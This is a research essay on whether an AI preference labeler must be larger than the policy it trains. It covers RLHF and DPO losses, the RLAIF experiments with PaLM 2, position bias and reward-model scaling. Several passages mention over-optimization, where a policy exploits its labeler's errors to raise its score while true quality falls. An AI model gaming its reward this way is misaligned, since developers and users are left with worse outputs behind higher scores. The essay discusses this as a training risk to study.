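# Must an AI preference labeler be larger than the model it trains?

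## Labelers, reward models and policies, and what "larger" can mean

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example responses. Developers then sample two responses to the same prompt, determine which is better, and adjust the model to make responses like the better one more probable. At first, people made all the comparisons. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) credit the "Constitutional AI" work of 2022 with the first attempt to give part of the job to another language model, and they estimate that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

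Whether a model that grades another must be the larger of the two depends a good deal on which model "the grader" refers to and what "larger" means. Developers have mostly used larger graders, which seems a natural choice. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) describes the usual practice as having an advanced model such as GPT-4 label data for a less advanced one.

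In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Here, the policy is the model being trained, and its actions are its responses. The *preference labeler* is the model that picks the better of two responses or scores a single response. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a 6B model has six billion parameters.

### From a pair of responses to a trained policy

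InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, is a well-documented early case. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on these gave the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline, which is the policy before any preference training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each prompt, and each ranking gives pairs of a better and a worse response.

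A language model can take over the contractors' second job. In the setup of Lee and colleagues, the labeler reads the prompt and both candidates, and the researchers record the probability it gives to "1" and to "2" as its next word. They then swap the candidates, repeat the measurement, and average the results, because labelers, especially small ones, tend to favor one position regardless of which candidate is in it.

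Most methods turn such labels into a training signal through the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of $y_1$ beating $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

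The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Developers can now train a *reward model*, a network with parameters $\phi$ that outputs a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\Big(1 + e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_l) - r_\phi(x,y_w)}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labeled pairs, $y_w$ is the response the labeler picked (the winner), $y_l$ is the other one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. The expression in brackets equals $-\log\sigma$ of the winner's lead, so the loss is small when Bradley-Terry gives the labeler's choice a high probability. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below.

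The labeler's work is now done, and the reward model stands in for it. During reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

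The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT baseline. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on responses similar to the starting policy's, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. The penalty also keeps the responses varied. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimization, where further training raises the score while true quality falls.

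Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. For any given reward function, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. One can solve that equation for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry only looks at the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

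$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$, the score that the policy implies for a response, replaces the reward model's $r_\phi(x,y)$. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Minimizing this loss makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, relative to the reference policy. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

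In both losses, the labeler's verdict only determines which response gets the subscript $w$ and which gets $l$. (Lee and colleagues keep the labeler's probability, say 60 to 40, which carries a bit more information.) A wrong label swaps the subscripts and pushes the policy the wrong way on that pair. But the labeler never has to write a good response, or even explain its choice.

The total compute a labeler uses depends on how often it runs. In the original form of DPO, it labels a fixed set of pairs once, so using a very large labeler is practical. Lee and colleagues make the same point about their own version of the reward-model pipeline. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses the online form of DPO, in which the current policy keeps producing new pairs and the labeler judges them throughout training. This makes a very large labeler much less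 practical.

### Three models with three sizes

Up to three models can be involved (a labeler, a reward model and a policy), and people who say that "a small model supervised a large one" may mean any two of them. InstructGPT is a common source of this confusion. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters and used a single 6B reward model for all of them, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of the model that scored it.

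Their reasons were practical. A 175B reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which made it less suitable for supplying the starting weights of the value function, an auxiliary network that predicts rewards during reinforcement learning. The 175B model also needed far more computation. Using one reward model throughout made policies of different sizes easier to compare. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models "led to equally strong PPO models" (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used), but the paper mentions this only in passing, so it is weak evidence.

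InstructGPT shows only in a limited sense that a 6B judge can train a 175B policy, because people made the judgments and the reward model only had to reproduce them. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as those contractors agreed with one another (72.6%). InstructGPT therefore supports the claim that a small network can pass on people's preferences to a much larger policy, but it provides very little evidence about whether a small network can form those preferences itself.

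A year later, Meta's researchers made a different choice. For *Llama 2* (2023), they started their reward models from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chat model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. They wanted both models to have the same knowledge, because a mismatch in either direction could lead the reward model to give high scores to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. This is a reason to match what the models learned in pretraining, for which parameter count is only a rough proxy, but not a reason to make the reward model larger. The researchers also collected new human preferences before each round of training, since a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the chat model's responses change.

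The sizes line up as follows in the works introduced so far.

| Work | Labeler | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | human contractors | 6B | 1.3B, 6B, 175B |
| *Llama 2* | human annotators | started from chat checkpoints | up to 70B |
| Lee and colleagues, main setup | PaLM 2 Large | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | PaLM 2 Extra-Small |
| Tao and Li, main setup | 125M | none (DPO) | 1.3B to 13B |
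| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 14B | none (online DPO) | 0.6B to 8B |

Only the last three rows are directly relevant to whether an AI labeler must be larger than the policy it trains, because the first two cover reward models trained on human feedback.

### Four ways for a labeler to be larger

"Larger" literally means having more parameters, which are easy to count. But people usually care about size because of what tends to come with it, starting with general capability, which is how well a model does across ordinary tasks like mathematics, coding and answering questions.

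Labeling accuracy is something else again: the share of pairs on which the labeler agrees with a reference, usually human labels. One can measure it for the policy as well, simply by asking the policy to judge, so it makes sense to say that a labeler is more accurate than the policy it trains. Accuracy can move a long way while the parameter count stays put. Raychev and colleagues took a 4B judge that agreed with their reference on 60.0% of pairs and trained it to 83.2%. (Their reference was a 32B model that had itself learned from Reddit votes, so this is agreement with a model and only indirectly with readers.)

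The last sense of "larger" is computation per judgment. A labeler can answer with a single word or write several paragraphs of reasoning first. Asking twice with the order of the responses swapped doubles the computation, and taking a majority vote over sixteen attempts multiplies it by sixteen. A small model that reasons at length can use more computation per judgment than a large one that answers immediately.

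In practice these four often rise together, which is probably why people rarely separate them. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) includes a comparison where they don't. Each test prompt in the benchmark has four responses that differ in style, such as in formality or length, and is worded so that exactly one fits. An 8B reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, put the fitting response above a rival in 69.97% of pairs. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model with nearly thirty times the parameters, reached 69.77% when it ranked all four responses together and 58.08% when it scored them one at a time.

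The model with far more parameters, and surely far more general capability, was no more accurate at labeling. Its accuracy also fell by almost 12 points when only the way of asking changed. I think part of that drop may be an artifact of the scoring rule, because the benchmark counts a tie as an error and a model that gives round-number scores will tie often. A 7B model that scored responses one at a time got 43.77%, which is worse than flipping a coin. Ties can't explain why the larger model had no lead over the smaller one, though. The smaller model was also more consistent. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the 8B model kept the same ranking across all three wordings 57.95% of the time, against 16.34% for the large model. The benchmark is narrow, since language models wrote its prompts and responses and only style varies, and nobody trained a policy on these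 judgments.

The 8B model was itself trained on preferences from large labelers. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), these included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several open models of 70B parameters or more, with search-equipped models added in the final stage. Citing the 8B model as a small labeler that can compete with a large one therefore confuses the reward model with the labeler.

### The argument that the labeler should be larger

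With the terms apart, the case for a larger labeler runs like this:

1. Larger labelers label more accurately.
2. More accurate labels give better policies.
3. A policy cannot safely be trained past its labeler.

Therefore the labeler should be larger than the policy.

*Llama 2* supports the first two premises. It reports that larger reward models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and that, everything else being equal, an improvement in the reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement" in the chat model. Lee and colleagues found that the first premise held for prompted labelers and proposed the second as a hypothesis. The third draws on the worry about over-optimization, in which a policy finds and exploits its labeler's errors. In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported that a 4B policy kept gaining from judges larger than itself, though they add that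 this doesn't show judging to be intrinsically harder than writing.

If larger labelers are more accurate and accurate labels are useful, a larger labeler is worth having for a policy of any size. Neither premise compares the labeler with the policy. The claim that the labeler must be larger than the policy therefore depends almost entirely on the one premise that does compare them, which is that a policy can't safely surpass its labeler.

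That claim is also unclear about what "past" means. If it means past the labeler in parameter count, the claim is hard to justify. If it means past the point where the labeler can tell better responses from worse ones, the claim is much more plausible, but it only requires a labeler that is accurate enough on the policy's responses. Turning that into a requirement about parameter count takes the first premise again, which holds only when other things are equal. The 8B and 235B models had very different training for the task, so their near-tie doesn't refute the premise, but it does show how little we can conclude from it when other things differ.

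The meaning of "larger" matters when a model is more capable than any available labeler. If a labeler's general capability limits the model it trains, the developers of the most capable model have no suitable labeler, and people can't fill the role on tasks where the model already outperforms them. If the limit is labeling accuracy, a less capable labeler might still work, provided that someone can train it to judge responses it could not have written and can check that it does.

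## The experiment in which labeler and policy had the same size

A fairly direct test of the argument is to train the same policy twice, once on labels from a larger model and once on labels from a model of its own size. Lee and colleagues at Google did this in 2023 and published the final version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They used three versions of PaLM 2, then Google's newest language model: Large (L), Small (S) and Extra-Small (XS). TechCrunch reported at PaLM 2's launch that Google gave no parameter counts, so the size ratio between L and XS isn't public. Lee and colleagues only call L "much larger". The missing ratio doesn't affect the same-size comparison, where labeler and policy were both XS.

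### Two labelers for one policy

The main task was to summarize Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 XS on all but a small held-out part of a collection of 123,000 posts with summaries to produce the SFT baseline. For preference pairs, they used 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Each comparison consists of a post, two summaries and a person's choice between them. The labeler judged the pairs without access to the human choices.

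The researchers gave the labeler definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage, and asked it which summary was better and why. After it wrote an explanation, they took its probabilities for "1" and "2" and averaged them over both orders of the summaries. They trained an XS reward model on these labels, then used it to train an XS policy with reinforcement learning. For the same-size version, they replaced the L labeler with XS and changed nothing else. The XS labeler had to decide itself which summary in each pair was better, which InstructGPT's 6B reward model never had to do.

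The summaries in OpenAI's pairs came from its own models, which had 750M to 6.7B parameters, and from people. The labelers therefore never judged summaries written by the policy being trained, so the reward model had to generalize from their labels to the policy's summaries.

### Labels 15 points apart

The labeler's size made a large difference to the labels. PaLM 2 L agreed with the human choice on 78.0% of pairs, S on 73.8% and XS on 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. (Size may matter less once labelers are trained for the job: in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), accuracy on the same task rose only from 60.7% at 0.5B to 62.9% at 7B.)

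Lee and colleagues rely on a comparison that is too favorable to L when they conclude that it does well in absolute terms. They compare its 78.0% accuracy with an estimate that people agree on 73–77% of such pairs. The human figures come from pairs of summaries by a single 1.3B model, at every level of confidence. On those pairs, OpenAI's hired labelers agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. But Lee and colleagues measured L's accuracy only on pairs where the human had chosen with high confidence, meaning one of the two lowest or two highest scores on a nine-point scale.

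Such pairs are easier to judge. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue that agreement depends heavily on how far apart the two summaries are in quality. They give two extreme cases from the same data, one pair that split 22 annotators evenly and another on which all 22 made the same choice. OpenAI's team set its own high-confidence thresholds so that labels above them would match the researchers' choices about 80% of the time, which is probably a fairer comparison for the 78.0%. XS was probably right on fewer than 62.7% of the pairs it labeled for training, since those included the hard ones.

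Much of the trouble with XS was position bias. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, XS picked the same position both times on 56% of pairs, compared with 21% for S and 18% for L. On those pairs, the order mattered more to XS's answer than the summaries did, and 99% of the time it picked the one shown second. When L picked the same position twice, it was usually the first.

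Judges newer than PaLM 2 still show position bias, but their size doesn't reliably predict how much. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges and measured how far each one's rate of choosing the first response was from one half. An 8B model, Qwen 3, had the largest bias, at 0.192, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) was more biased than the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini (0.013). In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the responses led to inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for an 8B Llama model, but on only 44.4% for a 4B Qwen model.

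### Nearly the same policy

The XS labeler's labels were much worse than the L labeler's, but the policy trained on them performed nearly as well. Human evaluators preferred the L-labeled policy's summaries to the SFT baseline's 71% of the time, and the XS-labeled policy's 68% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Both win rates are partly due to length. People tend to prefer longer summaries, and the L-labeled policy's averaged 164 characters against the baseline's 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rates for summaries of equal length. Both policies had an estimated win rate of 59%. The correction removes the difference between the labelers, but it also shrinks the apparent gain from training, with the L-labeled policy's lead over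 an even split falling from 21 points to 9. It may overcorrect, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more, and Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect.

The researchers also trained a policy on the original human choices. Its reward model was the most accurate of the three, meaning it reproduced the largest share of held-out human choices.

| Source of the labels | Labeling accuracy | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate over SFT baseline | After length correction |
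|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | (the reference) | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Evaluators compared the policy trained on human labels with the one trained on labels from the AI labeler L, and preferred each half of the time. Training a reward model on both kinds of label was no better than training it on human labels alone.

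### Where the gap went

Some of the 15 points probably come from the way accuracy is calculated. Accuracy counts a label of 51 to 49 as either right or wrong, while the reward model in this experiment trained on the probabilities themselves. Averaging over both orders turns position bias into labels close to 50 to 50. Suppose XS gives whichever summary comes second a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.8 in the other. The average is 0.55 to 0.45. Even if that label is wrong, it does little damage, because it teaches the reward model to score the two summaries almost equally.

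If XS was right half the time on the 56% of pairs where position decided the answer, it must have been right on about 79% of the rest to reach 62.7% overall. The same assumption gives about 84% for L. The two may therefore have been only about five points apart on the pairs where each gave a consistent answer, which is where its labels carried the most weight. The assumption is crude, and XS was probably consistent mainly on the easier pairs, but the calculation shows that 62.7% can be a poor description of the labels the reward model learned from.

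Training a reward model on the labels narrowed the gap further. Its accuracy was 74.2% with L's labels and 66.4% with XS's, a difference of about 8 points. With XS's labels, it was more accurate than XS itself, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. One reason may be that a reward model scores each summary separately, so it can't favor one because of its position. Scattered errors in the labels also partly cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs.

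The remaining 8-point gap in reward-model accuracy led to a difference of 3 points or less between the policies. The pattern holds when the human-labeled policy is included. Reward-model accuracy then spans 13 points, and the win rates over that range differ by 5 points, or by 2 after length correction. Lee and colleagues saw something similar on two dialogue tasks, where L did the AI labeling. For helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels was 76.0% accurate and the one trained on L's labels was 67.8% accurate, yet their policies beat the baseline 64% and 63% of the time, respectively. For harmless dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels was again more accurate (72.1% against 69.7%), but evaluators judged 76% of its policy's responses harmless, against 88% for the AI-labeled policy and 64% for the baseline.

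### A better policy from a less accurate reward model

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that label accuracy matters, though the results above might seem to show otherwise. They trained two policies on labels from L, changing only the labeler's instructions. Detailed instructions with a written explanation gave the same 78.0% accuracy as before, and a short prompt that asked which summary was better gave 76.1%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels in 59% of direct comparisons, significantly more than half. After length correction, the figure was 55%.

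So a 2-point difference between labels had a visible effect, while a 15-point difference had hardly any. More surprisingly, the reward model that produced the better policy was the less accurate one, at 74.2%, against 77.9% for the one trained on labels from the short prompt.

One possible reason is that the held-out pairs are OpenAI's. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score PaLM's summaries, which change as training goes on, and a model can judge the OpenAI pairs well but PaLM's summaries less well. Later work found similar mismatches. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation, in a synthetic setting, between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. By 2025 the mismatch was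 familiar enough that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* started from it.

The prompt comparison therefore gives some support to the premise that more accurate labels produce better policies, but an agreement percentage doesn't show which pairs a labeler gets wrong or how confident it is in those errors. Lee and colleagues are also cautious about this result, since it is based on two policies.

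The instructions also affected accuracy, though less than shrinking the labeler from L to XS. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt, without asking for an explanation, cut L's accuracy from 77.4% to 69.8%, below S's 73.8%. Extra computation didn't reliably improve accuracy. Asking for an explanation usually improved the labels on summarization, but averaging over sixteen randomly sampled explanations lowered accuracy from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with larger losses when the sampling was more random.

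### What a p-value of 0.07 leaves open

If the two labelers had led to equally good policies, a gap of three points or more would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so chance can't be ruled out, but this is not evidence that the labelers were equal. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about six points in the larger labeler's favor. A large advantage for the larger labeler on this task is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible and, before length correction, is the best single estimate.

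Even that interval is probably too narrow. Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 rating instances across all their experiments, with three raters on each. A p-value of 0.07 for a three-point gap would require around 1,500 verdicts per policy, so the test seems to have counted each rater's verdict separately. Raters who read the same summaries tend to agree, so three of their verdicts carry less information than three independent ones.

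Results also varied between evaluations. The L-labeled recipe with detailed instructions won 71% of comparisons with the baseline in the main evaluation and 67% in the prompt experiment. After length correction, its win rate instead rose from 59% to 63%. Both shifts are larger than the gap between L and XS. The short-prompt policy won 63% against the baseline, less than the XS-labeled policy's 68%, even though the labels used to train it were 13 points more accurate. Differences of a few points between separate evaluations therefore mean little, and this comparison doesn't show that XS was the better labeler.

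Lee and colleagues report no direct comparison of the L-labeled and XS-labeled policies. It would have been more informative, because evaluators would have seen both policies' summaries of the same post. In the prompt experiment, the two policies had win rates of 67% and 63% over the baseline, and evaluators preferred the first 59% of the time when comparing them directly. The human-labeled and L-labeled policies had win rates of 73% and 71%, but evaluators preferred them equally often in a direct comparison. The three-point gap between the L-labeled and XS-labeled policies could therefore correspond to a similar preference for the L-labeled policy or to no preference.

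### The policy's starting point as its judge

In this experiment, the labeler and the policy had the same number of parameters but different skills. The labeler was a version of PaLM 2 XS tuned to follow instructions in general, while the policy started from a version tuned to summarize Reddit posts. The policy was therefore not labeling its own outputs, and the instruction-tuned model may well be the better judge. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strict self-improvement.

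They came closer with a method that does without the reward model. The labeler reads one response and rates it from 1 to 10, and the researchers take the average of the ten scores, weighted by the labeler's probability for each:

$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

Here $P(i\mid y,x)$ is the probability that the labeler gives score $i$ to response $y$ to prompt $x$. If it splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, the response gets a score of 7.5. The reward is this score rescaled to a range from −1 to 1. The labeler now has to run throughout training, so Lee and colleagues used XS to save computation.

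On summarization, the policy trained this way beat the SFT baseline 74% of the time (65% after length correction). Evaluators preferred it to the same-size policy described above 60% of the time (56% after correction). Both policies used the same XS labeler, so the gain came from how the researchers used it. They suggest two causes. The policy learns directly from the labeler's scores, so none of its judgment is lost in training a reward model. The labeler also always scores the policy's current responses, whereas a reward model's training data become outdated as the policy changes. Scoring one response at a time may also have helped by removing the effect of response order, since this labeler had a strong position bias. That is only a guess, because Qwen3-235B became much less accurate in Zhou and Li's benchmark when it scored responses one at a time.

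For helpful dialogue, the starting policy and the labeler were the same checkpoint, and the trained policy beat it 66% of the time. In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues set this beside the 63% that the ordinary method reached with labels from L. The two results differ in both labeler and method, so the comparison doesn't show that XS judged better than L would have. The 63% falls to 61% after length correction, and there is no corrected figure for the 66%. Still, the model improved by training on its own scores, an idea that later self-labeling methods took much further.

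Another model had a small part in all of these results. Lee and colleagues chose which checkpoint of each policy to evaluate by taking four that earned high rewards, having an off-the-shelf language model judge how often each one beat the baseline, and reading about a dozen examples themselves. They don't give that model's size. If it was L, a judge larger than the policy helped to choose even the self-labeled checkpoint. The judge could only help choose among four checkpoints already trained with XS as the labeler, so it can't account for most of the improvement. But comparing checkpoints with a separate judge is also a good way to catch over-optimization, and a developer without a better judge would have to do without that check.

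The evidence on labeler size is also narrow. Lee and colleagues trained policies with labels from two sizes of model only on summarization, and they report no policy trained on labels from S. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same Reddit data and one other dataset. They likewise didn't find their method sensitive to which language model made the initial labels, but people then corrected many of the doubtful ones. Preference training also doesn't always work. On a further dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, Lee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement over the baseline from either human or AI labels after correcting for length.

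Summaries are also easy to check, because the judge has the post and any careful reader can see whether a two-line summary leaves out the main point. A labeler with 62.7% accuracy on easy pairs could still improve a policy of its own size, which is encouraging for the supervision of more capable models. But the XS policy was probably no more capable generally than the XS labeler, so the experiment never tested a labeler on responses too difficult for it to judge.

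## What makes a labeler accurate: size, training and reasoning

The first premise in the case for a larger labeler is that larger labelers are more accurate. This was true of the three PaLM 2 labelers, but they had no special training in judging and were compared on only one kind of text. A better test varies only size, then holds size fixed and varies the training or the computation per judgment. In such tests, size clearly helps on questions with a correct answer and helps much less on matters of taste, and good training data can make up for a fortyfold difference in parameters.

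### Where size helps

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test by Anthropic of whether a language model could replace people in labeling harmful responses. The test used 438 comparisons, each a conversation with two possible replies. The researchers themselves decided which reply was more helpful, honest and harmless, and scored the models against those judgments. About half of the comparisons came from an older set on which models already scored well over 90%. The other half were new and harder, and included pairs where a harmless and helpful reply should beat an evasive one.

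Accuracy rose with model size up to 52B parameters, the largest size tested. If that trend continued, models above 52B would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, without being trained on such labels themselves. Writing out some reasoning first helped the larger models significantly, so in 2022 reasoning mostly added to the advantage of size rather than replacing it.

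Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, separated kinds of preference that the Anthropic test had mixed together. They trained three sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where users' votes determined the better answer. They then followed the loss on twelve test sets as the training data grew:

- On adversarial sets, where the worse response is well written but off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong, every size improved steadily.
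- On objective sets, where an answer key or a program test settles the matter, the 1.5B model didn't improve on any of the six. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The 72B model improved on all six.
- On subjective sets, which record the opinions of people or of GPT-4, no size kept improving with more data, and the 7B and 72B models were about equally good.

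In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tuned 7B and 72B models on the same existing preference datasets, without the StackExchange stage. This comes close to testing the effect of size alone. The tuned models are reward models, which a developer can also use as labelers. The table gives their accuracy, corrected for differences in length and formatting, after training on the largest dataset (about 800,000 pairs).

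| Test set | Source of the reference label | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | answer key | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| PPE, GPQA (difficult science) | answer key | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| PPE, MATH | answer key | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| RM-Bench, math | answer key | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| OffsetBias (well-written but wrong) | flaws built into the worse response | 83.4% | 87.9% |
| PPE, human preference | votes of chatbot users | 66.2% | 68.1% |
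| RMB, helpfulness | GPT-4, checked by people | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| RMB, harmlessness | GPT-4, checked by people | 62.9% | 60.5% |

The larger model gained 11 points on broad knowledge and 2 on users' votes. In mathematics, the gain depended heavily on the test set. It was 11 points on one set and almost nothing on the other, although both take their problems from the same collection.

Part of the small gain on subjective sets may come from the reference labels. Suppose a reference label picks the response that most people would prefer with probability $q$, and the labeler picks it with probability $a$. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

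$$A = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.75$, roughly the rate at which people agree on summaries, a perfect labeler would score 75%. Raising $a$ from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the measured accuracy from 65% to 70%, so the measured gain would be half the real one. A 2-point gain on users' votes could therefore reflect a real gain of about 4 points, which is well short of the gain on broad knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also blame style. Their models relied on length more than the human voters did, but larger models relied on it less than smaller ones. This puts the larger model at a disadvantage on a test set whose annotators like long answers. After they corrected for style, the 72B model moved ahead of the 7B model on two of the three subjective sets and stayed slightly behind on the one that GPT-4 had labeled.

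The harmlessness result conflicts with the one from 2022. The larger model was less accurate on that set with all three tuning datasets, although the gap was only 0.2 points with one of them. Both sizes also did about 9 or 10 points worse after training on the 800,000 pairs than after training on a dataset of 7,000. The two datasets probably reflect different standards of what counts as harmful. Bai and colleagues instead gave their labelers a written principle, and a larger model may be better at applying one. It has no such advantage when its training data follow a different standard from the test.

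### How far training can replace size

*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows how much training can improve small reward models. The researchers trained models of 0.6B to 8B parameters on 26 million preference pairs and compared them with older reward models on seven benchmarks. Their 1.7B model averaged 75.2, while the best older model, with 70B parameters, averaged 73.8. The smaller model scored higher on five benchmarks but lower on RewardBench, the oldest and most widely used (90.3 against 95.1), and on its successor, RewardBench v2 (68.3 against 76.5).

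Size still mattered when the training data were the same. The four models built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 at 0.6B, 75.2 at 1.7B, 77.8 at 4B and 79.3 at 8B. An 8B model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8, so switching the starting model at 8B made a bigger difference than going from 1.7B to 8B with Qwen3. The researchers didn't train a 70B model on their own data because of the cost, but they expect it would have done better still. The comparison is therefore consistent with the first premise for models with equal training.

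The 8B Skywork model matched a 235B judge in Zhou and Li's 2026 test, but it was right on only about 70% of pairs. The high averages from 2025 therefore don't hold for every kind of preference.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs was more accurate than the 72B model trained on 7,000 pairs on five of the eight objective sets, by as much as 9 points on one of the math sets. Wang and colleagues report the figures but don't make this comparison themselves. The 72B model was still more accurate on the two sets that depend most on knowledge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, though by only 0.3 points on GPQA. Preference data can teach a model how to compare answers, but a few hundred thousand comparisons can't teach it much about subjects like chemistry or law.

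The order of training matters too. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, trained reward models on labels from a 70B Llama model and tested them against human labels. With the usual method, a 2B model was 59% accurate on harmlessness, 69% on helpfulness and 71% on summarization, and an 8B model scored 71%, 76% and 82%. They then gave the models a mixture of easy and hard pairs, in order of increasing difficulty. The 2B model rose to 68%, 72% and 79%, within 3 or 4 points of the 8B model trained the usual way. (The 8B model improved as well, so the gap between the sizes remained.)

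Adding more data isn't enough by itself. When the Skywork researchers added 12 million pairs without checking the labels, the reward model was no better than before. With checked labels, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the best older 70B model.

Most of that benefit came from people. In a test of one round of the process, filtering the pairs with language models raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already verified added 0.9 points over filtering without such examples. So a small judge can replace a much larger one partly because it learns from careful human judgments. This approach is much harder for tasks on which people can't reliably tell which response is better.

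### Several judgments from one model

A developer can also use more computation per judgment. The simplest way is to run the same model several times and combine its answers, which helps only if the answers vary. An ordinary reward model always gives the same response the same score, but a model that writes out its judgment can reason differently each time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a judge of this kind, DeepSeek-GRM, from a 27B Gemma model. For each prompt, the judge first writes principles for evaluating the responses. It then criticizes the responses in light of those principles and gives each one a score from 1 to 10. The researchers repeat this $k$ times, shuffling the order of the responses, and add up the scores:

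$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in judgment $j$. Summing the scores reduces the effect of any judgment that happened to rest on a poor principle, and gives a finer scale. Two responses that both score 7 in one judgment tie, but they will rarely have the same total after 32 judgments.

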